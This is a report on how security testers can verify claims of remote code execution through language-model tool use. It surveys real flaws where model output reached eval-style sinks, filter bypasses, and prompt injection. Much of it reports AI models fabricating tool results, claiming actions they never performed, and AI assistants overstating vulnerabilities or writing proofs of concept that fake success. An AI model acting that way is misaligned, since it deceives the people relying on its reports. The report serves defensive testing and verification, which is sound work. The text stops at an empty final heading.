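# Testing for remote code execution through language model tool use: how to verify a claim

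## How a language model comes to run code, and what a tester must decide

Remote code execution (RCE) is a security failure in which someone who should only be able to send input to a system makes it run code of their choosing. For example, a visitor to a website might type a carefully written query into its search box that makes the web server start a program instead of returning search results. The visitor can then often read files, alter records or reach other machines on the same network. Security testers have looked for such failures in web servers and databases for decades.

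By itself, a language model only takes in text and generates text. But developers now connect models to tools, which are ordinary functions that search a database, fetch a web page or run Python code. Once a model has tools, text typed into a chat window can lead to a command running on a real computer, which gives testers a new place to look for remote code execution.

The same model can also produce convincing command output when no command has run. If a tester asks a chatbot to list the files on its server and gets back a tidy list, that is weak evidence that a command ran, because the model may have generated the list without reading the server's disk.

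### One tool call, from question to reply

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, sets out the exchange between application and model in five steps. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, they run as follows:

1. The application sends the question to the model, together with a description of each available tool. One of the tools is `get_weather`, which takes a location.
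2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names `get_weather` and gives "Paris" as the location.
3. The application parses the request and runs its own weather code with "Paris" as the input.
4. The application sends the result, say 25 degrees, back to the model, with an identifier that ties the result to the request.
5. The model writes the reply, which tells the user that it is 25 degrees in Paris.

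The model may write several tool calls before its final reply, or none.

The tool's code runs only in step 3. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." For most tools, the developer's application runs the code. For a few, including web search and code execution, Anthropic's servers run it, and they may repeat the loop several times before the application receives anything. So a command that one company's chatbot triggers may run on another company's machine.

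An outside tester usually sees only step 5, the finished reply in the chat window. The tool call and its result pass between the application and the model, where the developer can log them. The model generates new text for the reply, with the tool result as part of its input, and no step in the loop checks the reply against the result. The reply can therefore omit or garble a result, or describe a result when the model made no tool call.

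### Where text becomes action

The word "Paris" does no harm in step 3, because the weather code only looks it up. A data-analysis assistant carries more risk, because it runs code that the model writes. For example, a user might load a table of sales figures and ask which five countries sold the most. The model writes a line of Python that sorts the table, and the application passes that line to a function that runs it, then returns the answer to the model. Security engineers call a function that executes the text it receives a sink. Typical sinks include Python's `eval()` and `exec()`, which run code supplied as a string, and any function that starts a shell command.

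The user's message shapes the model's output, which the application runs. Unless something blocks or changes that output first, a user who can steer the model chooses what the application runs.

PandasAI is an open-source library for asking questions about tables of data. Versions up to 2.4.3 implicitly trusted any code the model generated, according to *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Anyone with access to the chat prompt could run their own Python inside the application's process. The library had filters that blocked certain imports and allowed only approved functions, but *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how a security team at the chip maker NVIDIA got past them. The team concluded that filtering alone cannot make model-generated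 code safe to run, and it recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever code runs in it.

These components have a poor repair history. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in PandasAI in April 2023. The maintainers released mitigations in July 2024, after NVIDIA had reported more problems, and in November NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that got past the mitigations. Langroid, a framework for building applications on language models, has a similar history. OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that Langroid's table-chat agent passed possibly untrusted input to an evaluating function in the pandas data library. The developers fixed this, but OSV's *CVE-2026-25481* records a way around the fix, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) reports another route to code execution through the same agent.

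Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes a security review of an assistant the organisation was building to answer plain-English questions from its product ratings data. Include Security, the firm hired to examine the design, found that a component of LangChain, a popular framework, ran all but the last line of the model's code through `exec()` and the last line through `eval()`. A function named as a sanitiser only trimmed spaces, backticks and the word "python" from the code. Vulnerability databases listed the problem as fixed in a later version, but the developers had moved the code to a directory for experimental features, where it still worked as before. A tester therefore can't settle a claim of RCE by looking up a version number, because a component listed as patched may still be vulnerable.

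### The model as carrier

The model in the data-analysis assistant is meant to write code, but a model that is only meant to fill in a tool's arguments can also deliver code to a sink. Microsoft's *Prompts become shells* (2026) describes a hotel-search agent that the company's researchers built with Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for such agents. For the request "Find hotels in Paris", the model supplied the city name as an argument. The framework then pasted the argument into a string of Python that filtered the hotel list, and passed the whole string to `eval()`. If the argument contained code instead of a city name, that code ran on the host machine. A filter was meant to block such arguments, but the researchers bypassed it. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

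Microsoft blames the framework, which treated the argument as safe, and not the model, which turned a request into a structured tool call as designed. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) makes the same argument for web applications in general. It shows how eight classic web vulnerabilities, including the injection of database queries, page scripts and operating-system commands, could each arise in an application that contains a language model. In each case the weakness is in an ordinary component, such as a database layer that runs any query it receives. The model usually doesn't create the weakness, but it gives an attacker a way to reach it.

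This argument fits some cases better than others. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian leave out the case in which a model's output runs directly as program code, so their survey doesn't cover the data-analysis assistant. Microsoft's hotel agent fits their account well, because pasting untrusted text into `eval()` was a known mistake long before language models. PandasAI fits less well, because the product's purpose was to run model-written code and no single careless line explains the flaw. CERT/CC traces the flaw to the difficulty of keeping code and data apart in AI chatbots and agents. Even so, the application, not the model, created the danger by running untrusted code without containment.

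The model still affects how often an attack succeeds. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran one set of attacks on a test application with seven different models, and susceptibility varied a good deal among them. A tester's attempt may therefore fail because the model did not comply, even though the sink is unprotected.

### What the published advisories contain

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, tested the idea that the flaws are ordinary ones against the public record. They collected 295 security advisories that GitHub, the code-hosting site, published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mention language-model components. They then counted the weakness classes, using the labels of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software flaws. The six most frequent were these:

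| Weakness class | What goes wrong | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | Input becomes part of code that the program runs | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | The program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, which can trigger code | 22 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | Input changes the meaning of a command | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | Input changes a command to the operating system | 19 |
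| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Input becomes a script in a web page | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Input picks out a file beyond the permitted folder | 18 |

Four of the six can lead directly to code running on a server. None is new, and Shifat and colleagues found no weakness class specific to language models in the set. The counts are rough because the researchers selected advisories by keyword, and 35 of the 295 concern packages that have little to do with language models. One advisory can also carry several labels, so adding the counts does not give the number of advisories.

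An advisory about a language-model package may also describe an attack that doesn't involve a model. For instance, an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in how a library loads saved files before any model has produced output. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) examined 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components and found 41 in which the attack required the model. In 20 of these, code or an expression generated by the model reached a function that evaluates it, as with the data-analysis assistant. In another seven, the attack worked through the model's choice of a tool or its arguments.

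Shifat and colleagues marked prompt injection in 18 of the 100 advisories they read closely, which seems to suggest a much larger role for the model than Ma and colleagues found. But Shifat's team sampled from packages connected with language models and labelled each advisory's exposure pattern, while Ma's team required proof that the attack needed the model and left out doubtful cases. Both teams studied published flaws in open-source software, so their results don't show how common RCE is in the private applications that companies build with that software.

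### What counts as remote code execution

Reports often confuse RCE with prompt injection. Prompt injection is input, typed by a user or hidden in material the model reads, that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. It is one way an attacker may reach a sink, but most of what it can achieve falls well short of RCE. For example, if an instruction hidden in a web page makes a chatbot recommend the wrong hotel, the prompt injection has succeeded without running any code.

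The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which ranks risks in language-model applications, lists prompt injection and improper output handling separately. Improper output handling means the unsafe use of what a model writes. The latest edition drew on research into thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection remains first and improper output handling is last, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Improper output handling was fifth in the 2025 edition. For a claim of RCE, it matters at least as much as prompt injection because it covers what happens at the sink. OWASP also has a list for agents, systems in which a model takes actions through tools, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* shows that it includes "Unexpected Code Execution" as a separate risk.

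Reading or writing a file is a different finding from running code. Microsoft found a second set of flaws in Semantic Kernel, in functions that move files between a sandbox and the host machine. The model could supply the file path, so a prompt could make the agent read or write files on the host. Reading a file may expose passwords, but it does not run the attacker's code. Writing a file leads to code execution only if something on the host then executes the file. Microsoft showed that this could happen, so it could fairly describe the whole chain as RCE. A tester who has shown only that a file appeared should report a file write.

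In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send network requests to places the attacker cannot reach. The attacker chooses only the address, and the server's existing code sends the request. This can also be mistaken for RCE because the request does come from the server.

### Five explanations for one observation

A tester may see a sign of execution, such as command output in a reply, a pop-up box on the screen, or a request arriving at the tester's own server. The sign has five possible causes, which this report labels A to E.

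- Explanation A: nothing ran. A tester asks which user account the server runs under, and the model answers with a plausible name without writing a tool call. Anthropic makes the underlying point to developers: a model can describe an action, but only a tool can perform it.
- Explanation B: code ran in the tester's own browser. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a demonstration against the DeepSeek chatbot, in which the model's reply contained a script and the chat page displayed the reply in a form that the browser would execute. That is cross-site scripting, a real vulnerability, but the script ran on the user's side and the server never executed it.
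- Explanation C: code ran in a sandbox provided for it. A user asks an assistant for a calculation, and the assistant runs a few lines of Python with Anthropic's code execution tool. The user chose the task, real code ran on a real remote machine, and everything worked as the provider intended.
- Explanation D: another tool caused the effect. TicketOracle, a concert-ticket chatbot that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built for their experiments, gives its model a single tool, which fetches whatever web address it receives. A tester who supplied the address of their own server would see a request arrive from TicketOracle's machine, although none of the tester's code had run there.
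- Explanation E: code ran where the tester's input should not reach. In Microsoft's hotel agent, text that belonged in a city field ran as Python on the host.

Only explanation E is RCE. Explanations B and D can still be serious and are worth reporting under their own names. Explanation C is usually a feature, though owners and testers sometimes dispute what a sandbox was meant to allow.

The first evidence a tester sees rarely points to a single cause. Command output in a chat reply fits A, C and E equally well, because the model may have made it up, or a command may have produced it in a sandbox or on the application's own server. A reply that shows no output can be just as misleading. In one of the TicketOracle attacks, the tool fetched an internal address that deleted a user's record and returned an empty page, so the chatbot truthfully reported an empty response.

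### Ground rules for a safe test

A tester needs written permission from the system's owner before sending the first test message. The document should name the application, the accounts, the kinds of test it covers, and a contact in case something goes wrong. If the application uses a language model, the code may run on the model provider's servers. A chatbot's owner cannot authorize an attack on a machine that belongs to Anthropic or Microsoft, so the tester has to find out who owns the machines involved and get each owner's consent.

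The test should leave only a harmless marker that proves the code ran. Microsoft opened the calculator program on a machine running its own test agent. One example in NVIDIA's account creates an empty file with a distinctive name. Either marker would convince an engineer without putting anything of value at risk. Deleting or changing a record is never an acceptable marker on a live system, as the deleted TicketOracle user shows.

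Testers should keep real data out of the test, because even an ordinary question can be enough to expose it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a shop's chatbot that gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses to anyone who supplied an order number. Testers should use invented records and test accounts. If real data appears anyway, they should stop, keep only what the owner needs to find the fault, and tell the owner.

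Testing should also stop once the tester has properly verified that one harmless command ran, since that establishes that their input reached a sink. Exploring the machine afterwards would add risk for the owner without strengthening the proof.

A tester can tell the five explanations apart using computed challenges, measured delays, callbacks, planted tokens, repeated runs alongside control runs, and the application's source code, logs and runtime traces.

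## Fabricated command output and where it comes from

On a Linux machine, the command `id` shows which user account is running it. When a web server on Debian or Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux, runs the command, the output is typically `uid=33(www-data) gid=33(www-data) groups=33(www-data)`, because both systems give web servers the account `www-data` with the number 33. Language models can reproduce this line without access to any server because their training text includes many forum questions and write-ups of old attacks that contain it.

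The output of `ls`, which lists files, is nearly as predictable. The top folder of almost any Linux machine contains `bin`, `etc`, `home`, `tmp` and `usr`, so a model that lists those names will usually be right. Fabricated output can therefore be accurate. If a chatbot answers `www-data` and the owner confirms that the server runs as that user, the model may still have guessed the most common answer.

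### Simulated shells built to deceive

Security researchers have measured how well language models can fabricate command output because they want to use this ability in honeypots, which are decoy computers that defenders leave exposed to watch what intruders do. Older honeypots such as Cowrie answer commands from fixed templates, while newer ones use a language model to write the answers.

*ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on 1,032 sequences of three Linux commands, each sequence on a single subject. For example, a sequence might ask for the addresses of a wireless network interface, then its configuration, then its hardware. The researchers ran every command on a real Linux machine and had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge each honeypot's answers against the real output. The judge's verdicts on authenticity matched those of human annotators about 91%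 of the time.

The language models' answers looked more authentic than Cowrie's, but they became less authentic as the sequence went on, and the models had difficulty keeping details consistent from one command to the next. They were better at keeping track of explicit details, such as port numbers, than relationships, such as which address belongs to which interface. Cowrie was more consistent because its templates never change.

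*Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 handled simple commands better than complex ones. The model also responded slowly and had trouble giving the correct date and time.

Most tests on people are small. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, lists studies with 4, 10 and 12 participants and one with 89. For *SBASH* (2025), nine people familiar with the command line rated how realistic a shell simulated by a small Llama model was. One complained that the arrow and tab keys did not work as they do in a real terminal, and another found the shell suspiciously slow.

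A chat window has no terminal keys to test, and a screenshot does not show how long the reply took. A honeypot also has to stay convincing through a series of an intruder's commands, whereas a false bug report needs only one convincing answer to one simple command, which is the task models do best.

### Kang's false report

In Cyber Defense Magazine's *Fake (Hallucinated) Remote Code Execution (RCEs) in LLM Applications*, Abraham Kang, a security researcher at Grammarly, describes a bug report that claimed to show arbitrary code running through a company's AI assistant and retrieving internal information. The reporter attached a screenshot and a video. The prompt asked the assistant to show the output of `id` on its own system.

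When Kang sent the same prompt, the assistant produced output for `id`, but with warnings and explanations that the reporter's evidence lacked. Kang concluded that the reporter had asked the model to leave them out, and reproduced the effect by sending two messages before the prompt. In the first, Kang conceded that the model could not execute commands and asked for the output alone. In the second, Kang told the model to stop warning and apologising, and to show "idealized output" for any Linux command. The model then produced output for `id` without warnings or any sign that it was an illustration. A requested delay never happened, which was further evidence that no command had run.

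This is explanation A, in which nothing ran. The reporter did not need to edit the screenshot, because the model had written those words. The reporter misled readers by leaving out the earlier messages, so anyone assessing such a report should ask for the whole conversation and repeat the test in a new one. Even a full transcript may not show every instruction the model received, since some assistants let users save instructions outside the conversation.

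### When the tested model invents a tool result

Kang's messages asked for invented output. Models also invent results without being asked, which can mislead even an honest tester who has read the entire conversation.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models as agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The agent reported a tool's result when no tool had run in 42.5% of runs with Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B and 38.5% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but in none with GPT-4o or one of the small Qwen models. These are low estimates, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

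The surrounding software caused much of the problem. Among the commercial models, Gurram found 469 runs in which the software carried out no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without carrying out the request, so the answer described a result the model had predicted. In an application built this way, a developer who searches the model's text for a tool call will find one even though no tool ran.

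The rates therefore depend on both the model and its software, and they will differ in other applications. One Qwen model made tool calls in 61% of runs with Gurram's software and in 93.5% with a built-in function-calling interface. Whether the tools are simulated seems to matter less. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a separate set of tasks, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter.

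Gurram also ran a small test of human readers. Three people marked 100 runs as correct or incorrect, and Gurram could automatically check 85 of them against the tools' true output. The check disagreed with the majority verdict on 18 runs. In eight of those 18, the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result, which most of the annotators accepted. They had seen only a description of the task, without the tool's data, much like a tester looking at a chat window.

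A model can also misreport a tool that did run. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool and then gave it a useless result, such as a garbled string instead of a bank balance. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 14.1% of 688 questions dishonestly. All but one of these answers presented a value that the result could not support. The exception withheld the value but gave a false reason.

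The rate of dishonest answers depended mostly on whether the tool returned an error status. When it did, the model reported the failure every time. When the tool returned a success status with a blanked-out value, dishonest answers reached 45.3%. That figure overstates how often the model made up a value, because Sethi and colleagues also counted answers that passed on the useless value as though it were real.

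The most relevant case for testing command execution is an empty result with a success status, which led to dishonest answers 8.1% of the time. A sandbox that silently discards a forbidden command could return such a result. If the model then fabricated output, the log would still contain a real tool call. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring the model to state whether retrieval succeeded before it answers. When Sethi and colleagues did this, the overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%.

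Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have also reported fabricated tool results outside the laboratory. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects their complaints. Claude Code can run several tool calls at once, and if one fails it may cancel the others, leaving their results empty or ambiguous. These users say the model then sometimes writes the output it expected. The page's author sells a handbook on the problem, and the complaints can't show how often it occurs. But the trigger fits what Sethi and colleagues found in controlled conditions. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that encountered obstacles, such as an unavailable download tool, and claimed to have completed operations they had not performed.

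Newer models invent output less often. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave its models coding tasks and counted misleading final reports, including false claims about completed actions or access to tools. The older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a second test, the models needed a search tool that was unavailable, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions in its own products, so testers can't use the results to estimate how often a given application will invent output.

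### When the reporter is mistaken or dishonest

Kang suggests that some testers who report fabricated output may not know enough about language models to recognise it, while others may want the money. Companies often pay thousands of dollars for a good command-injection finding, and sometimes $10,000 or more. A dishonest reporter can also fake other evidence, and Kang warns that even a ping from the server can carry a forged source address.

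The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, have given the fullest account of the burden such reports create. The security reports they receive mostly concern flaws in curl's code, not chatbots, but the incentives are similar. In January 2026 curl received seven submissions to its bug bounty programme within sixteen hours, and 20 in the first weeks of the year, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of that month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed incentives to "make up 'problems' in bad faith".

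Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had tried milder measures first. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported from one of his talks that curl added a form asking reporters to declare any use of AI. Reporters answered honestly three or four times and then stopped admitting they used it. Bans did little, because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Stenberg blamed people more than AI, which had made it easy to submit reports.

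In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports had stopped being a problem for curl. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all of them showed signs of AI use, yet the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, at least the level of 2024. More of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

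Stenberg's figures do not show how much of the improvement came from better tools and how much from ending the payments. Nearly every good report in those figures also involves AI, so AI involvement is now a poor reason to dismiss a report. About five in six reports to curl still do not describe a vulnerability.

### When the tester's own assistant overstates a finding

Most testers now use an AI assistant, which can make the same kind of mistake as the chatbot they are testing. In *AI in Vulnerability Discovery*, Cashdollar and Lefton (2026) give an example from their work at the internet company Akamai. Claude Code examined a Vivotek device's firmware and reported a command injection with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The firmware did put user input into a shell command, but the input was an integer, so an attacker could not have inserted a command.

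Asking the assistant for a proof of concept, a small program or input that triggers the flaw, may not catch the error. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes a test on 1,214 AI-written bug reports, some true and some false, about seven large programs including Chromium and Firefox. About half of the proofs of concept from ordinary coding agents were invalid, and OpenAI's Codex almost always claimed success even when the bug report was false. The paper's own system, which added validation to the same kind of agent, produced almost no invalid proofs. On a similar budget, people had to check 366 candidates from the ordinary agent but only 82 from the new system, which also found more valid ones.

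Some invalid proofs run and appear to work. *PoC-Gym* (2026) examines AI-written exploits that passed an automatic check but never reached the vulnerable code. Some had a successful outcome written into them, and others simulated the vulnerable behaviour. *SmartPoC* (2025), which covers blockchain programs, warns of exploits that pass because the model has redefined a key function of the target.

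In a test for remote code execution, an assistant might write a small imitation of the target application that contains its own call to `eval()`, attack the imitation and report success. The code would run and produce real output, but on the tester's own computer. The tester therefore needs to check which program the exploit attacked as well as whether the exploit ran.

A label in an assistant's report does not prove that a finding is real. In May 2026 Stenberg received an analysis of curl by one of Anthropic's newest models, which listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes him as finding the word "confirmed" a little amusing, because the AI had applied it to its own findings.

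In *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities*, XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, sensibly recommends treating a model's finding as a hypothesis until an observable effect on the real target supports it. When XBOW's agent suspected a database injection in Z-Push, a mail-synchronisation server, its system reported the flaw only after repeated timing measurements agreed. XBOW also argues that smarter models cannot solve the problem of hallucinated findings, because a model reasons about what should happen and does not observe what did. That goes too far for a model with tools, which can send a request and measure the response.

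### Signs that raise suspicion

Some features of command output should make a tester doubt it, although each can also appear in genuine output. The obvious one is a generic user name such as `www-data`, `root` or `ubuntu`, because a model that makes up output will use a common name. But these names are common because real servers use them. For example, many applications run in containers (isolated packages of software), where processes often run as `root` by default.

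Round or identical dates in a file listing suggest that the output is invented, but don't prove it. Files on a computer in daily use usually have scattered dates, but some tools that build containers give every file the same date, often 1 January 1970, so that two builds of the same software match exactly. A wrong current time is also suspicious because simulated shells have trouble with dates, though a real server may use another time zone. A correct date doesn't prove that the shell is real, since a model can give the correct date if the application includes it in the prompt.

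A tester may also request the same command twice and get different answers. If the machine's name or the list of files changes for no apparent reason, the model may be inventing each answer. But real output can also change, because a large service may send each request to a different server or start a new container for it. Matching answers don't prove that the command ran either, because the model can copy its earlier reply within a conversation or make the same likely guess in a new one.

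Contradictions between the outputs of related commands are more informative, because Wang and colleagues found that models often fail to maintain such relationships. For example, one command may list a network address under one interface and the next command may list it under another. The tester has to rule out that the two commands ran on different machines before treating this as fabrication.

Output can be strange and specific and still be fabricated. A model can easily invent a machine name such as `3f9c1a7be042`, which looks too odd to be made up but is in a common format for container names. The tester can't recognise the correct name without already knowing it, which is why a computed challenge asks for a value that the tester can work out independently.

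## Asking for a result that only running code could produce

In a computed challenge, the tester generates a random string and asks the application for a value that it can in practice obtain only by running code on that string. The tester calculates the same value on a separate computer and compares the two. The thousands of examples of `id` output that a model may have seen don't help it here, because the string is new.

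The calculation is usually a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, always gives the same 256 bits for the same input, which programs normally display as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). The word `hello` gives a value that begins `2cf24dba5fb0`, while `Hello` gives one that begins `185f8db32271`. Because one capital letter changes the whole result, knowing one string's hash doesn't help predict the hash of a similar string. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the only feasible way to find an input from its hash is to try inputs one after another.

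### One challenge from start to finish

1. The tester's computer generates a random string, for example 32 hexadecimal digits from the operating system's random number generator.
2. The tester asks the application to calculate the SHA-256 hash of that string and to reply with the first 12 digits.
3. The tester calculates the hash independently and keeps the answer out of the conversation.
4. The tester compares the two values, and the application passes only if all 12 digits match.

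Each digit has 16 possible values, so 12 digits give 16^12, or about 281 trillion, possible answers. A million guesses would succeed with a probability of about 3.6 in a billion. Asking for four digits would leave a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing correctly, which is too high for an automated scanner that tests thousands of applications. Asking for all 64 would give the model more digits to miscopy without making the proof more convincing in practice.

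The string has to come from a random number generator because a model may have memorised the hashes of common words. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the hash of "hello" as an easy question for this reason in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. According to *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026), an attacker can also easily acquire a table of hashes for every word in a language. If the model chooses the string, the test proves little, since the model may choose one whose hash it has seen.

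A correct hash in a screenshot is also weak evidence if the reporter chose the string. The reporter could have calculated the hash separately and told the model earlier in the conversation to give it as the answer, much as Kang's reporter apparently told a model to leave out its warnings. When the company repeats the test, it should therefore choose its own string.

### LLMSmith's three questions

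In 2024, Liu, Deng and colleagues presented LLMSmith, a system that looks for RCE in applications built on language models, in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. While testing one application, they asked for lines 5 to 10 of a file called `test.py` and received peculiar text. The developer and a review of the code confirmed that the application could not execute code and that the model had invented the lines.

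LLMSmith therefore sends an application three questions before it tries any system command. The first two require the application to compute the SHA-256 hash of a random-looking string and to decode a short text in base85 (an encoding that represents data with 85 printable characters). The third is a long calculation that multiplies an eight-digit number by a five-digit number, divides the result and adds another product. An application passes if it answers at least two questions correctly. Of the 51 applications in the study, 20 passed.

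Liu and colleagues chose these tasks because they assumed a model without code execution could not do them. But under the two-of-three rule, an application can pass with a wrong hash if it gets the decoding and the arithmetic right, so the screen's reliability depends on how hard those two tasks are without running code.

Base85 decoding treats each group of five characters as a number in base 85 and converts it into four bytes. LLMSmith's text has 15 characters, so decoding it takes only three conversions, using numbers of no more than ten digits. A model that can do exact arithmetic in writing can also do these conversions.

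Reusing LLMSmith's exact strings is also a problem, because the paper prints all three questions. Anyone can calculate the answers and post them online, where a web search tool may find them or a later model may learn them in training. A correct answer may therefore come from search or memory rather than from running code. A tester's own strings have a similar problem after one use, because some applications keep earlier conversations and could return an old answer.

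### What models can now calculate without tools

Models have become much better at arithmetic since Liu and colleagues' work. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested models on multiplying seven pairs of numbers, the hardest of which had nine digits each. In May 2025, the latest models from Google and Anthropic got four of the seven right, and no model got the hardest. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right in five attempts each. The 2025 run marked answers to the hardest product against a wrongly rounded value, so the comparison is imperfect for that product.

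Much of the improvement depends on whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications and 91.4% of divisions right with maximal reasoning, but 14.2% and 6.6% with minimal reasoning.

The most recent figures come from *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), which tested ten language models on 120 multiplication problems and 100 addition problems. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, including those of two 20-digit numbers, and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. LLMSmith's calculation is far smaller than that, so a correct answer no longer shows that an application ran code, because a strong reasoning model could produce it alone. The same is almost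 certainly true of the decoding, so the two-of-three rule can no longer exclude explanation A, that nothing ran.

The count of 20 applications is probably more reliable than the rule, because the models available in 2024 were much worse at arithmetic. Smaller models are still bad at it. In Mohsenvand's test, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b got 3 of 20 products right at the longest length, and a very small Qwen model got none. But an outside tester often doesn't know which model an application uses, and the owner may change the model at any time.

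Asking for the output of a short program is not much safer. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) gave models the source code and input for 400 test cases and disabled tools, retrieval and code execution. Each case had a short run and a long run of the same program. The models also had to give the values of certain variables during the long run, once inside a loop and once just after it. The best results came from GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning:

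| What the model had to predict | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output of the short run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output of the long run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables inside the loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

The type of program also matters. Thirty of the cases used one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about them, and none of the other model settings answered any correctly. A year earlier, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) had reported that most models failed entirely at long program runs once they had to track changing values and apply rules repeatedly. The two benchmarks differ too much to measure progress, but a tester can no longer assume that a model must run a script to predict what it prints.

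None of these studies reports how often a current reasoning model correctly calculates a SHA-256 hash without tools. Sun and colleagues included hash questions in their benchmark, but they combined the no-tool results for those questions with results for 17 other kinds of task.

SHA-256 is hard to compute without running code. For a short string, the calculation takes 64 rounds and 600 additions of 32-bit numbers, plus many operations that rearrange and combine bits. A single early mistake changes the whole result. If a model got each addition right 99% of the time and made no other errors, it would finish correctly about 0.2% of the time. At 99.9%, it would succeed about 55% of the time. A model that answers without written reasoning has almost no chance, but a strong one with a very long reasoning budget might succeed.

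### Choosing a harder calculation

A tester can close this gap by asking for repeated hashing. The application hashes the random string, then hashes the result, and so on for 10,000 rounds. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second. A model working in writing would need at least six million additions, far more than any chat application's output limit would allow. Length was already a problem in Mohsenvand's test, where several of the open-weight models failed mainly because they ran out of permitted output. The tester has to specify whether each round hashes the raw bytes or the hexadecimal text, because the two give different answers.

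A simpler checksum would be a poor test because a model can work it out without running code. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reproduces a model's written reasoning as it turns a 31-character string into a number from 0 to 99. At each character, the model multiplies the running total by 256, adds the character's numerical code and keeps the last two digits. It correctly gets 29. Even a guess would have had a 1% chance of being right.

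### Control runs without tools

A control run shows what happens when no code should run. In most tests, the tester repeats the test without the request to execute anything. A computed challenge must include a request for the value, so the tester instead disables the tools and asks the same kind of question. If the model still returns the right hash, the challenge was too easy or the answer came from somewhere else, and a pass in the main test no longer shows that code ran.

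Telling the model not to use tools does not disable them. Sun and colleagues told six models "do not use any tools" but left the tools available. On 450 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B still made an average of 639 tool calls per run, although Qwen3-4B made only 13. To disable the tools, the application's owner should leave their descriptions out of the request to the model and switch off any code execution that the model's provider offers on its own servers.

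The control should otherwise match the main test, with the same model, developer instructions and reasoning setting. The GPT-5 results show how much the reasoning setting alone can affect results. The control should also start in a new session, as every question did in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, and use a new random string so that the model can't repeat an answer from the main test.

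An outside tester usually can't change an application's tools. If the application discloses its model, the tester can send the challenge to that model through the provider's API, with no tools attached. This is a weaker control because the application's owner may have chosen different settings. Repeated hashing is especially useful here because it makes the result depend much less on how well the model calculates.

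### Wrong answers from applications that do run code

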